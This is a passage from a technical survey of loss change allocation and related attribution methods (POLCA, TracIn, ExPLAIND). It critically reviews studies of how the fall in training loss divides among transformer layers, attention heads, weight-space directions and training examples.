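If all the output weights are equal, the slope of the loss with respect to the attention weights is zero, because where the head reads makes no difference. Attention therefore has no first-order allocation until the output weights differ. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that taking one step on the output weights, then one on attention, and then training the output weights further solves the task. Taking one step on attention first and then training only the output weights fails for some target symbols, however long that training lasts.

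*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar order for attention-only models with several layers, trained on natural text from very small starting weights. If $\tau$ is the number of steps times the learning rate, the matrix that produces the token scores grows in proportion to $\tau$, the value matrices to $\tau^2$, and the combined query-key matrices roughly to $\tau^4$. These formulas hold only early in training. They are the same for every layer, so they give no order by depth, and they describe the size of the weights rather than their loss change allocation.

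The order can also change with the training settings. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, trained a 20-layer model with 270 million parameters. They measured how concentrated attention was in the upper half of the layers and how much attention the lower half gave to earlier copies of the current token. Both measures passed their thresholds at the same checkpoint, 3 percent of the way through training.

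Zhu and colleagues then cut the learning rate to a quarter early in training, but only for the query and key matrices in the upper layers. The lower layers passed their threshold at the same point as before, but the upper layers did not pass theirs until 20 percent. Average perplexity over three runs improved from 26.8 to 26.3. The same change barely helped a model similar to Meta's LLaMA models, and they attribute most of the difference to its gated feed-forward block, which multiplies two signals together.

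### Synchrony and order at different timescales

Layers' allocations can peak on the same steps even if the layers do most of their learning at different times. Suppose each layer's allocation is the product of a fast-changing factor shared by all layers and a slowly changing factor of its own. If the shared factor doubles at steps 101 and 3,001, every layer's allocation peaks there, even if one layer's own factor is largest early in training and another's is largest late.

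| Step | Shared factor | Allocation, lower layer | Allocation, upper layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| 101 | 2 | −0.016 | −0.004 |
| 102 | 1 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| 3,000 | 1 | −0.001 | −0.004 |
| 3,001 | 2 | −0.002 | −0.008 |
| 3,002 | 1 | −0.001 | −0.004 |

Both layers peak at steps 101 and 3,001, but the lower layer contributes most around the first peak and the upper layer around the second. The layers would appear to learn together in a plot of single steps, but in order from the bottom up in sums over thousands of steps.

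However, the top-20 procedure would miss some of this synchrony. If the pattern continued through a long run, the lower layer's 20 largest peaks would all come early and the upper layer's would come late, so few would match. The 12 shared peaks in MNIST-FC therefore imply that its three layers also did much of their strongest learning in the same part of the run. For CIFAR-ResNet, Lan and colleagues searched only the first 400 of 5,000 steps, so the layers' main periods of learning could have separated later.

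## Allocation in transformers: layers, sublayers and attention heads

An attention head's allocation is the sum over all the parameters in its slices of the query, key, value and output matrices. In the earlier example, with vectors of length 512 and eight heads of width 64, head $h$ owns rows $64(h-1)+1$ to $64h$ of the query, key and value matrices, and the columns with the same numbers in the output matrix. If $R_h$ stands for these numbers, then

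$$A_h=\sum_{M\in\{Q,K,V\}}\;\sum_{r\in R_h}\sum_{c}\bar G^{M}_{rc}\,\Delta W^{M}_{rc}\;+\;\sum_{r}\sum_{c\in R_h}\bar G^{O}_{rc}\,\Delta W^{O}_{rc}$$

where $\Delta W$ is the movement of each weight and $\bar G$ is its average slope along the step, taken from the evaluation gradient. For the third head, this means rows 129 to 192 of three matrices and columns 129 to 192 of the fourth.

Many models add a bias, a list of constants, after each matrix multiplication. The query, key and value biases split by head in the same way as the rows. The output bias doesn't belong to any one head, because the layer adds it once, after combining the heads, so it is best reported separately.

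Parameters shared between heads need more care. In grouped-query attention, four heads may share one key matrix. The matrix's slope is the sum of its slopes through each head, so multiplying each of these slopes by the matrix's movement gives that head's share of the credit. If a shared weight moves by −0.01 and has a slope of 0.3 through one head and −0.1 through another, its allocation is −0.002, with −0.003 from the first head and +0.001 from the second. With this split, credit from a movement that only exchanges scale between queries and keys cancels within each head, because that head's scores do not change.

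Tied embeddings, where one table both encodes the input tokens and scores the possible next tokens, can be divided by use in the same way. The 32-layer model in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) has tied embeddings but no biases. Its 512 heads are 96 wide and have 589,824 parameters each, so every attention weight belongs to a head, and only the embedding table has to be divided by use.

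### Sum or mean per parameter

A component's total allocation depends partly on how many parameters it has. Dividing by that number gives a mean, which can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example with realistic sizes:

| Component | Parameters | Total allocation | Mean per million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 16.4 million | −0.80 | −0.05 |
| Feed-forward block | 2.1 million | −0.40 | −0.19 |
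| Attention block | 1.05 million | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The embeddings account for the largest total share of the fall in loss, but the smallest mean share per parameter. Only the totals add up to the whole fall in loss. The mean is useful for comparing components of different sizes, but it depends on how many nearly inactive parameters a component includes.

### Translation models in 2020

This choice affects the main result about embeddings in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, in which Conghui Zhu and colleagues applied LCA to models that translate between German and English. These models have an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Zhu and colleagues found that, averaged per parameter, the contributions of the word embeddings and the softmax matrix, which turns the decoder's final vectors into token probabilities,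 to the fall in loss were very small.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the embeddings score low because training updates them less often. A rare word's input vector has a slope of zero unless the word occurs in the mini-batch. Infrequent updates cannot explain the softmax matrix's low score, because every token's probability enters the calculation at every position, which gives every row a slope at each step. The size of the two tables could explain both scores. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of length 512, each table would have 16.4 million parameters, about five times as many as an encoder layer, so a table with a fifth of the layer's mean would have about the same total.

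The most frequent words received most of the allocation within the embeddings. Zhu and colleagues compared groups with equal numbers of words, so group size does not explain the difference. They suggest that this imbalance explains why models translate rare words badly. However, frequent words also make up most of the tokens over which the loss is averaged, so they would receive most of the allocation even if the model learned every word equally well.

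The comparison between layers is safer, because all encoder layers are the same size, as are all decoder layers. In the encoder, the first and last layers contributed most. In the decoder, each layer contributed more than the one before it. Both patterns appeared on training and test data.

The paper's introduction names the last encoder layer as the encoder's main contributor, but its conclusion names the first. The ranks from the test on 10,000 sentences support the conclusion. The first encoder layer ranked highest of the network's 15 parts with both the full gradient and Zhu and colleagues' sampled gradient, and the last decoder layer ranked second. The last encoder layer ranked third with the full gradient and fifth with the sampled gradient.

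Higher layers also tended to contribute more than lower ones in every interval of training. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that higher layers keep developing after lower ones have settled. The evidence is weak, because layers that learned on the same schedule but contributed unequal shares would produce the same pattern.

### Three training objectives in 2022

Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues (2022) published the most detailed study of allocation in transformers, *A Closer Look at Parameter Contributions*. They trained models of the size used in the examples above, with 12 layers and eight heads per layer, on causal language modelling, masked language modelling and translation. The causal model predicts each token from those before it. The masked model predicts a random 15 percent of the tokens, most of them hidden, from the text on both sides. The translation model has six encoder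 and six decoder layers. The main experiments used 1.9 million sentences from European Parliament proceedings.

In every model, each of the two feed-forward matrices had a total about an order of magnitude larger than each of the four attention matrices. This is partly because the feed-forward matrices are bigger, with 1,048,576 parameters each, compared with 262,144 for each attention matrix. If the difference in totals was tenfold, the feed-forward matrices still contributed 2.5 times as much per parameter.

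Vázquez and colleagues suggest another reason, that feed-forward updates draw on all tokens while attention updates depend on the tokens a head scores. This seems doubtful because every position also passes through the query, key and value matrices, so all their entries receive a gradient at every step.

The objectives differed more in how the allocation was distributed over the layers:

| Model (2022) | Attention matrices | Feed-forward matrices |
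|---|---|---|
| Masked | Mostly the last layers, some in the first two, little in the middle | High in the first layer, steep rise towards the last |
| Causal | Highest in layers 1 and 6–10, lower in the last layer | Rise through all layers, with the sharpest jumps in layers 4–7 |
| Translation, encoder | Query and key peak in layer 1; value and output are high in the first and last layers | Steady rise |
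| Translation, decoder | Similar to the causal model, but value and output fall less in the last layer | Moderate at first, then a steep rise |

Vázquez and colleagues propose, but did not test, that a masked model relies more on its upper layers because it has to build its representation of a missing word from the text on both sides at once, while a causal model relies more on its middle layers to process the preceding text.

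Their encoder results partly disagree with those from 2020. A steady rise with depth in the allocation to the feed-forward matrices, which dominate the totals, would put the first encoder layer near the bottom, but Zhu and colleagues ranked it first. Dividing by layer size cannot explain the difference, because the encoder layers are all the same size. The two teams used different data and possibly different evaluation gradients.

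Vázquez and colleagues smoothed the allocations with a 1,000-step moving average. All three models had their largest allocations early in training. The attention matrices in the masked model's middle layers settled early and then contributed little, while its embeddings, first layer and last three layers fluctuated for much longer. In the causal and translation models, the feed-forward matrices kept lowering the loss after the attention matrices had mostly stopped, especially in layers 10 to 12. The smoothing makes these slow trends visible but hides short events, because a 100-step burst would appear about a tenth as deep and spread over at least 1,000 steps.

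### Differences among the eight heads

Vázquez and colleagues also plotted each head's total over the whole run as a heatmap, with separate cells for its key, query and value slices. In most layers, the eight heads differed little. The exceptions they name are layers 1, 9 and 12 of the masked model, 3 and 7 of the causal model, and 5 and 7 of the translation model. They read similar heads as a sign of redundancy and dissimilar ones as a sign of specialization.

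The heatmap may understate differences within a layer because its colours are scaled to the spread of all its values. If two heads in one layer had allocations of −1.0 and −1.3 and the standard deviation across the heatmap was 3, they would have nearly the same colour despite a difference of 30 percent. The heatmap also leaves out the output matrix, so when a head's value and output slices exchange scale, the credit that passes between them does not cancel.

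Even equal allocations would not show that heads are redundant, because two heads can lower the loss by the same total amount while doing different jobs or learning at different times. A head is redundant if the model performs as well without it, which ablation can test. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) removed several heads from trained transformers without a statistically significant drop in performance, and in some layers one head was enough. But the small sorting models in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) needed every head in any attention layer they used.

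Vázquez and colleagues cite an earlier argument that heads become redundant because of attention dropout, which randomly switches off attention weights during training. Attention dropout cannot be the cause in their own models, which they trained without it.

Heads can also look more alike when they share a function. In a two-layer model with four heads per layer, *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) found that a single first-layer head was mainly responsible for attending to the previous token, but the induction behaviour was spread over several second-layer heads. If loss change were distributed in the same way, no single second-layer head would stand out, although the layer as a whole might.

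### How often a matrix raised the loss

In none of these experiments did a layer or sublayer raise the loss in total. Vázquez and colleagues also counted how often each type of matrix had a positive allocation at a single step:

| | Causal | Masked | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Key | 29 | 1,565 | 64 |
| Query | 24 | 2,055 | 64 |
| Value | 24 | 24 | 130 |
| Output | 24 | 6 | 113 |
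| First feed-forward matrix | 24 | 0 | 59 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 24 | 0 | 131 |
| Last step with a positive value | 1,072 | 59,727 | 2,673 |

If the count covers 12 layers over about 60,000 steps, the masked model's key matrices had positive values, meaning that their updates increased the loss, only about 0.2 percent of the time. In the causal and translation models, positive values occurred only in the first few thousand steps.

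The masked model's late positive values were almost all in the attention matrices of layers 2 to 5. Vázquez and colleagues take them as evidence that training with this objective is noisier. These matrices may instead have contributed so little that small fluctuations could push their sums above zero. Exchanges of scale between query and key matrices could also produce positive values. Adding each layer's query and key values together before counting would show how many of the positive values came from such exchanges.

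The contrast with the image classifiers of 2019, where whole layers raised the loss over a run, may therefore reflect the kind of network. Vázquez and colleagues suggest the task, architecture and size of the networks as reasons. The method may matter as much. They do not say which data they used for the evaluation gradient. If they used the batch that drove the update, the resulting bias would make positive values rare even in a network where some layers raise the loss. These transformers were also trained using Adam with a decaying learning rate, both of which probably make such layers rarer.

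The 2019 and 2022 results also concern different kinds of last layer. CIFAR-ResNet's last layer corresponds to a transformer's softmax matrix, not to its last attention and feed-forward blocks. So the large contribution of the last block found in 2022 does not contradict the 2019 result for the last layer.

### Seventeen runs with different data

Vázquez and colleagues repeated the analysis with English, German, Finnish and Estonian, with parliamentary and more general text, and with 0.7, 2 and 5 million sentences. Their summary covers 17 models, of which five are masked, five are causal and seven are for translation. The layer profiles varied much more with the objective than with the data, and the authors conclude that the objective and the architecture largely determine which parameters contribute.

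There were two exceptions. The Estonian masked model relied more on its initial layers and lacked the clear dip in the middle of its attention profile. The causal models for English and German had larger attention contributions in relatively early layers than those for Finnish and Estonian. Estonian also had the smallest dataset, so its results could reflect either the language or the amount of data. Some of the differences could also be variation between runs, because the paper reports no repeated runs with different random seeds. The agreement among the other models is more informative, since a layer profile that reappears across languages and datasets is unlikely to be due to chance in one run.

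### Totals too large to be nats

Vázquez and colleagues state that their allocations are in nats, but many of the totals are in the millions. A model that guesses evenly among 32,000 tokens has a loss of ln 32,000 = 10.4 nats per token, and the loss can't fall below zero, so all the allocations of a run can add up to a fall of only about 10 nats. No component had a positive total, so none could account for a larger fall than that.

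Two possible explanations come from the training software. Vázquez and colleagues used fairseq, a toolkit from Facebook. Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.criterions.cross_entropy* adds up the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, and fairseq's documentation, *Criterions*, describes the sample size as a separate output, used later to divide the gradient. Vázquez and colleagues' appendix lists a maximum of 2,048 tokens and 16 batches per update. If this means 32,768 tokens per update, the summed loss could fall by about 340,000 nats, which is still too little.

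The other possible factor is loss scaling. The models trained with 16-bit numbers, which round very small slopes to zero. To avoid this, Facebook's *Source code for fairseq.optim.fp16_optimizer* multiplies the loss by a large number before calculating the slopes, then divides the slopes by the same number when the optimizer takes its step. The starting scale is 128 in a copy of the toolkit's settings on Hugging Face and 32,768 in an older version of Facebook's code. With 32,768 tokens and a scale of 128, the totals could reach about 44 million. If the 2022 analysis used the slopes from before this division, that would account for the size of the totals. This is a guess, because the paper does not mention the scale and the version of the code it used is unknown.

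This scale can distort comparisons between layers because it changes during training; a constant factor would do little harm. With 16 batches per update on one processor, the current code raises the scale after 1,024 updates without a numerical overflow. Suppose a lower layer has allocations of −0.6 in the first half of a run and −0.1 in the second, and an upper layer has −0.2 and −0.3. The lower layer contributes more in total (−0.7 compared with −0.5). If the scale is four times as large in the second half, the recorded totals are −1.0 and −1.4, and the upper layer appears to contribute more.

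The published charts suggest that the scale did vary, at least between runs. The axis ends at −4 million for the main experiments, which used English text, and at −35 million for German models trained on the same corpus. Models of the same size and type should not differ that much in how far their loss falls.

Curvature could distort the totals further. The paper describes using a Runge-Kutta integrator, which is equivalent to Simpson's rule along a straight line, but the formula it gives is the first-order estimate. It reports no check that the allocations add up to the measured change in loss. In the 2019 runs, first-order totals far exceeded the actual fall in loss, and such an excess might not be spread evenly across layers.

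A changing scale does not affect comparisons between components at the same step, because it multiplies all of them equally. It also leaves the signs unchanged, so the count of positive values still holds. Totals over a run are less reliable, and the size of an allocation in one model cannot be inferred from its size in another. The lead of the feed-forward matrices is probably real, since it is large and appears in every model. The steady rise from layer to layer is more doubtful, because it could be partly an artefact if upper layers learn later and the scale grows. This might also explain the disagreement with the 2020 ranking of encoder layers.

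Anyone repeating the analysis could remove most of this uncertainty by taking the slopes after dividing out the scale, dividing by the number of tokens, and comparing the sum of the allocations with the change in the loss.

### Whether a head's allocation repeats across seeds

Heads in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two heads' slices in all four matrices leaves the layer's output unchanged, so head 3 in one run has no particular relation to head 3 in a run from a different random start. Averaging by number mixes unrelated heads. Suppose one head dominates in each of two runs:

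| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Run 2 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

The average shows two moderately important heads, although each run had a single dominant one. The layer total, −0.70, and the sorted list of allocations do not depend on how the heads are numbered, so we can compare them directly across runs. We have to match individual heads by what they do before comparing them.

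Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested how well such matching works. They trained language models of 26 designs, running each design 50 times if it had two, four or eight layers and five times if it had 12. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of every other run with the most similar attention weights on 100 prompts. They defined the head's stability as the average similarity of these best matches. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable in the deeper models, and stability fell as the prompts became longer.

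A high score does not guarantee that each head has its own counterpart, because several heads may match the same one. This matters most in the early and late layers, where Bali and colleagues found that heads resemble one another. Part of the high stability in these layers may come from having many similar heads to match.

They also found that AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads more stable in the deeper models than Adam did, with almost no change in perplexity. Stability was only weakly and noisily related to importance, but within later layers, ablating the less stable heads tended to have a larger effect. The allocations of these heads would be the hardest to compare between runs.

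Bali and colleagues compared attention weights, not allocations, so it is an open question whether matched heads also have similar allocations. A simple test would be to match the heads at the end of training and correlate their total allocations across runs. Even layer totals may differ between runs. In the two-layer sorting models of *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, the random seed determined whether the model used its second attention layer at all.

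### Larger decoder models

The models of 2020 and 2022 are small by current standards, and it is unclear how far their layer profiles apply to larger ones. Three searches of arXiv preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that divides the loss change of a larger decoder model among its layers or heads. One may exist, since the searches were brief and covered only arXiv.

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) comes close. It tracks the first-order estimate for language models of 14 to 472 million parameters, but for each model as a whole. It writes the estimate as a product of three factors:

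$$\|\Delta\theta\|\;\|\nabla L\|\;\cos(\Delta\theta,\nabla L)$$

The three factors are the length of the movement, the size of the gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the movement and the gradient. The same formula works for a single layer or head. It would show whether a component's allocation is small because it hardly moves, because the loss is nearly flat in its parameters, or because it moves almost at right angles to the gradient.

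The other recent work the search found is Kangaslahti and colleagues' 2025 adaptation of LCA, which uses directions in weight space that can span multiple layers and heads.

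## Dividing the loss change by direction and by example

A component's allocation is a sum over its individual weights, but a single weight may be the wrong unit for describing what a model learns. A skill can depend on thousands of weights, and several skills can share the same weight. Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and one skill depends only on their sum and another only on their difference. A training step lowers $u$ by 0.2 and leaves $v$ unchanged.

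| Unit | Slope of the loss | Movement | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $u$ | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Weight $v$ | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Direction of the sum, $(u+v)/\sqrt2$ | −1.41 | −0.141 | +0.2 |
| Direction of the difference, $(u-v)/\sqrt2$ | 2.83 | −0.141 | −0.4 |

The rows for the weights show only a small improvement from $u$, while the rows for the directions show that the step worsened the first skill and improved the second by twice as much. Both divisions add up to −0.2, as would a division along any other pair of perpendicular directions, so we cannot use the total to judge which one is more informative.

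### Directions of high curvature

In 2025, Kangaslahti and colleagues adapted LCA to directions that combine many weights, in a method they call projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA). They take the directions from the Hessian. Moving along an eigenvector of the Hessian changes the gradient only along that eigenvector, and the eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. At each of a series of checkpoints, they find the direction of highest curvature after excluding all the directions already found. In their arithmetic experiment, they added one direction every 200 steps, which gave 50 directions in a space of about 9.5 million dimensions.

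They then allocate the loss change of each token, not just the average over the data. If $m$ is the distance the parameters moved along direction $b$ between two checkpoints, the allocation for token $x$ is

$$P_t(x,b)=\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,m+\tfrac12\,\lambda_t(x,b)\,m^2,\qquad m=\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first term is the token's slope along $b$ times the movement along $b$. The second corrects for $\lambda_t(x,b)$, the curvature of that token's loss along $b$. Computing this curvature for every token would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it. They multiply the curvature of the average loss by the ratio of the change in the token's slope between the two checkpoints to the change in the average slope. This assumes that $b$ is also an eigenvector of each token's own Hessian, which they concede is unlikely.

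The correction simplifies if we ignore movement along other directions. The change in the average slope is then the average curvature times $m$, so the average curvature cancels and the correction is half the change in the token's slope times $m$. The whole allocation becomes $m$ times the mean of the token's slopes at the two checkpoints, which is the trapezoid rule that Lan and colleagues tried in 2019.

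The correction hardly changed the curves. An appendix describes the curves with and without it as very similar but lists a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987, so the two column headings are probably swapped. The learning rate was 0.00001, at most a hundredth of the rates in the 2019 runs with Adam, which probably explains why curvature had so little effect.

A larger concern is that fifty directions leave out almost the whole space, so their allocations need not add up to the change in the loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect a small set of high-curvature directions to contain most of the movement, but Song and colleagues found that the loss fell just as well when they removed the part of each update along the sharpest directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite this result and respond by collecting directions from many checkpoints and discarding those along which the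 average loss rises over the run. Comparing the sum of the allocations with the measured change in the loss would show how much of it the directions they keep account for.

### Projected loss and the start of a breakthrough

Adding up a token's allocations along one direction gives its projected loss, a curve that starts at zero and shows how much of the token's loss change belongs to that direction:

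$$L_b(x,\theta_t)=\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}P_i(x,b)$$

Kangaslahti and colleagues group tokens with similar curves using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that leaves outliers ungrouped. They cluster each direction separately, so a token that needs several skills can belong to several groups.

To date a breakthrough in a curve $f$, they choose the step $t$ that maximizes

$$[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

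This is the change over the next $\Delta$ steps minus the change over the last $\Delta$ steps. It is largest where a rising curve, such as accuracy, begins to rise, or where a falling curve levels off. The S-shaped loss of skill A in the earlier example falls fastest at step 1,000, but the formula with $\Delta=100$ gives about step 1,140, when 80 percent of the drop is over. The steep part of the drop begins around step 860, where the same expression is at its minimum. The formula as printed therefore finds the end of a drop in the loss, although the paper describes it as finding the start.

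A group of tokens has a "hidden breakthrough" if the average date for its tokens comes after the overall loss has flattened (step 1,000 in the arithmetic experiment). The definition sets no minimum size for the drop. Every curve has some step at which the expression is largest, and if a curve is only noise, that step is equally likely to be anywhere in the run. In a run of 10,000 steps, a group of such curves would have an average date near step 5,000 and so count as a hidden breakthrough.

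### Learning to carry in addition

The arithmetic experiment used a transformer with three layers, four attention heads per layer and about 9 million parameters. The model learned to add two three-digit numbers in 10,000 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues calculated allocations for the 5,000 output digits of 1,250 test problems. Two skills were known in advance: producing the digit for each place, and adding a carry from the place to its right.

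Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by place but did not isolate the carries. To measure how well a method isolated carries, Kangaslahti and colleagues used the largest share of carries in any cluster, which they call the cluster's homogeneity. They left out clusters made up mainly of carries into the thousands place, where the answer is always 0 or 1 and most methods did well.

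| Curves used for clustering | Highest homogeneity | Share of carries found | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| LCA, 50 single weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| Fisher information along the POLCA directions | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.284 |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
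| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.304 |

If the digits are random, about 47 percent of those in the tens and hundreds places involve a carry. The best cluster from the exact loss is 51 percent carries, only slightly above that base rate, while the best POLCA cluster consists almost entirely of carries.

The comparison with LCA provides limited evidence because Kangaslahti and colleagues used only the 50 weights with the largest values at the end of training. A weight can be large because it started large, and 50 weights are a tiny sample of 9.5 million. Kangaslahti and colleagues also did not test sums over heads or matrices, which is how researchers usually apply LCA. The random directions are more informative. They had no connection to curvature but still reached 0.902, well above the single weights, so most of the gain in homogeneity seems to come from combining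 many weights. Digits that require a carry probably have similar gradients, which would give them similar slopes along almost any direction.

Curvature matters much more for hidden breakthroughs. Only 3 percent of clusters had one with random directions, compared with 30 to 36 percent with the Hessian directions, so the lenient definition does not count every curve as a breakthrough. Noise could still explain the higher rate, because movement along sharp directions oscillates more than along random ones, and late oscillation could satisfy the definition.

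The figure of 0.973 is probably also optimistic. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings based on performance on this task, and they kept the Hessian directions because these did better on it than several alternatives. The methods with 50 directions or weights also had up to 50 separate clusterings to search for a good cluster, while the exact loss had only one. Chance would almost never produce a cluster of 150 digits, the minimum size, that was 97 percent carries. But a fair estimate would still require new problems and several training runs, with all the settings fixed beforehand.

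### Grammar in a small English model

The second experiment used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Kangaslahti and colleagues calculated allocations for 12,600 tokens and added a direction every 750 steps. They list 30 checkpoints for choosing directions in their settings, but a run of 14,000 steps allows only 18 or 19 at this spacing.

One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, when the projected loss fell for one of two groups, it rose for the other, usually by less. One group contained appositives, noun phrases that rename the one before, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The other contained similar noun phrases with another role, such as items in a list. Rosenfeld and Risteski similarly found that images of planes and birds pulled a network in opposite directions.

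Clusters of the exact loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training, and they revealed one simple skill, continuing a noun that spans several tokens.

English text has no list of skills to check the clusters against. Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled each cluster automatically by the parts of speech of its tokens and of the three tokens before them. They kept a label only if one or two parts of speech covered 70 percent of the cluster at each position, then refined the label by reading the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre. The clusters they present are therefore the easiest to interpret. They note that the other clusters may contain skills that parts of speech cannot describe.

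Projected loss can also fall without any improvement in the model's predictions. With a complete set of directions, a token's projected losses add up to the change in its actual loss. If the actual loss stays flat while one projected loss falls by 0.3 nats, the other projected losses must have risen by a total of 0.3. The model may have gained one skill while losing another, but an exchange of scale between two matrices, like the one between $a$ and $b$ earlier, could produce the same curves without changing any prediction. Changing the parameters along that one direction and measuring the effect on the cluster's tokens would help to distinguish these cases.

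Conversely, *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that models learned internal features before the task loss fell, and that removing individual features harmed the trained models' performance. Its abstract describes these "quiet features" as intermediate calculations that do not improve the output by themselves. Their formation may not appear in any projected loss, because allocation assigns no loss decrease to a change that only prepares for a later one.

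### Discarding curves that rise

In both experiments, Kangaslahti and colleagues dropped the directions along which the average projected loss rose over the run. In the English experiment they also dropped every token whose projected loss rose along the direction in question. These choices guarantee that the remaining curves fall on average, even where nothing was learned. If the final projected losses of many tokens were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, dropping the positive ones would leave an average of −0.08 nats.

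Discarding tokens does not by itself make the fall abrupt. If each curve were a random walk, the average of those that ended below zero would decline steadily from start to finish. Clustering partly explains a sudden drop shared by hundreds of tokens, because it groups curves with the same shape, including those that share a random jump by chance.

The researchers could test for this by splitting the tokens into two halves. They would use one half to choose the directions and label the clusters, then plot the projected loss of every token in the other half that fits the label, including those whose loss rose. A drop at the same step in both halves would be good evidence that the skill and its timing are real.

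### From directions back to layers and heads

A direction in weight space usually spans many layers, but its entries show how much of it lies in each. If $b$ has length 1, the squares of its entries add up to 1, so the share of a component $C$ is

$$\text{share}_C(b)=\sum_{j\in C}b_j^2$$

Rosenfeld and Risteski made a measurement of this kind when they located the sharpest direction in their ResNet-18. The share of a direction's squared weight that falls in a component needs a baseline, because larger components have more entries. In the arithmetic model, an attention head of width 128 has 262,144 parameters, 2.8 percent of the total, and a feed-forward block has 22 percent. A random direction would have about these shares of its squared weight in each. A direction with 28 percent of its squared weight in one head would therefore have ten times the share expected of a random direction.

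The shares do not show which component moved. Suppose a direction has an entry of 0.6 in layer A and 0.8 in layer B, so that B has 64 percent of the squared weight. If only A moves, by −0.1, the movement along the direction is 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.06. With a slope of 2 along the direction, it receives an allocation of −0.12, and the movement all came from A. To find the source, we can split the movement $m$ into the part from each component and multiply each part by the slope along the direction:

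$$A_C(b)=\langle b,\nabla L\rangle\sum_{j\in C}b_j\,\Delta\theta_j$$

These parts add up to the direction's first-order allocation. They still depend on the choice of directions, which depends on the scale of the weights. Measuring one matrix in units half as large leaves the allocation to each single weight unchanged, but it changes the Hessian's eigenvectors and therefore the directions.

Kangaslahti and colleagues say that one reason to divide the loss by direction is to find where in the weights a breakthrough occurs. However, they do not report how much of any direction lies in a given layer or head, so their clusters show which tokens changed together and when, but not where in the network the change occurred. Calculating this would require only the directions and parameters that their method already uses.

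### TracIn, the same sum by training example

The loss change can also be divided by the training example that caused the movement. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called TracIn. If every step uses one training example, TracIn assigns that example the whole reduction in a test example's loss at that step. A training example's influence is the sum of these reductions over all the steps that used it, and the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test example's loss. A positive influence means that the loss fell, which is the reverse of the sign convention in LCA.

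With mini-batches, several examples contribute to each movement. Garima and colleagues see no obvious way to divide the exact loss change among them, so they divide the first-order estimate instead. Under plain SGD, the movement is the sum of the examples' gradients times $-\eta/n$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $n$ is the batch size, so each example has its own part of the movement. The next table applies this to an invented step with two weights, $u$ and $v$, two training examples and a learning rate of 0.1. The test example has slopes of 2 for $u$ and −1 for $v$, and the training examples have slopes of (3, 1) and (−1, 2). As in LCA, negative values are decreases in loss.

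| | Training example 1 | Training example 2 | Sum, as in LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight $u$ | −0.30 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Weight $v$ | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Sum, as in TracIn | −0.25 | +0.20 | −0.05 |

LCA divides the change in loss among parameters, while TracIn divides it among training examples. Because TracIn sums contributions along the training path, much like a path integral, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as integrated gradients for training examples.

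TracIn has the same numerical errors as LCA. In a small network trained on MNIST, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimate and the actual loss change of a test example at each step. But a correlation doesn't reveal a consistent bias, because estimates that were all double the actual change would still have a correlation of 1.

Tracing every step is impractical for long runs, so the usual version of TracIn adds up products of gradients at a few checkpoints. Barez and colleagues warn that this may reduce its accuracy. The choice of checkpoints also affects accuracy. In the MNIST network, checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly gave better estimates than the same number of evenly spaced ones.

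Garima and colleagues tested whether TracIn could find wrong labels. They changed 10 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked the training examples by their influence on their own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two other methods. An example's influence on itself is a sum of squared gradient norms, so it is never negative. This same-batch bias is a flaw in LCA but is useful here, because mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients.

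### ExPLAIND, a table of weights, steps and examples

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, keep the rows and columns separate and extend the calculation to AdamW. They divide a model's prediction $f(x)$ into one term for each parameter $i$, training step $s$ and training example $k$:

$$\psi(s,i,k)=\left(\int_0^1\frac{\partial f_{\theta_s+r\Delta_s}(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,dr\right)\times u_{s,i,k}$$

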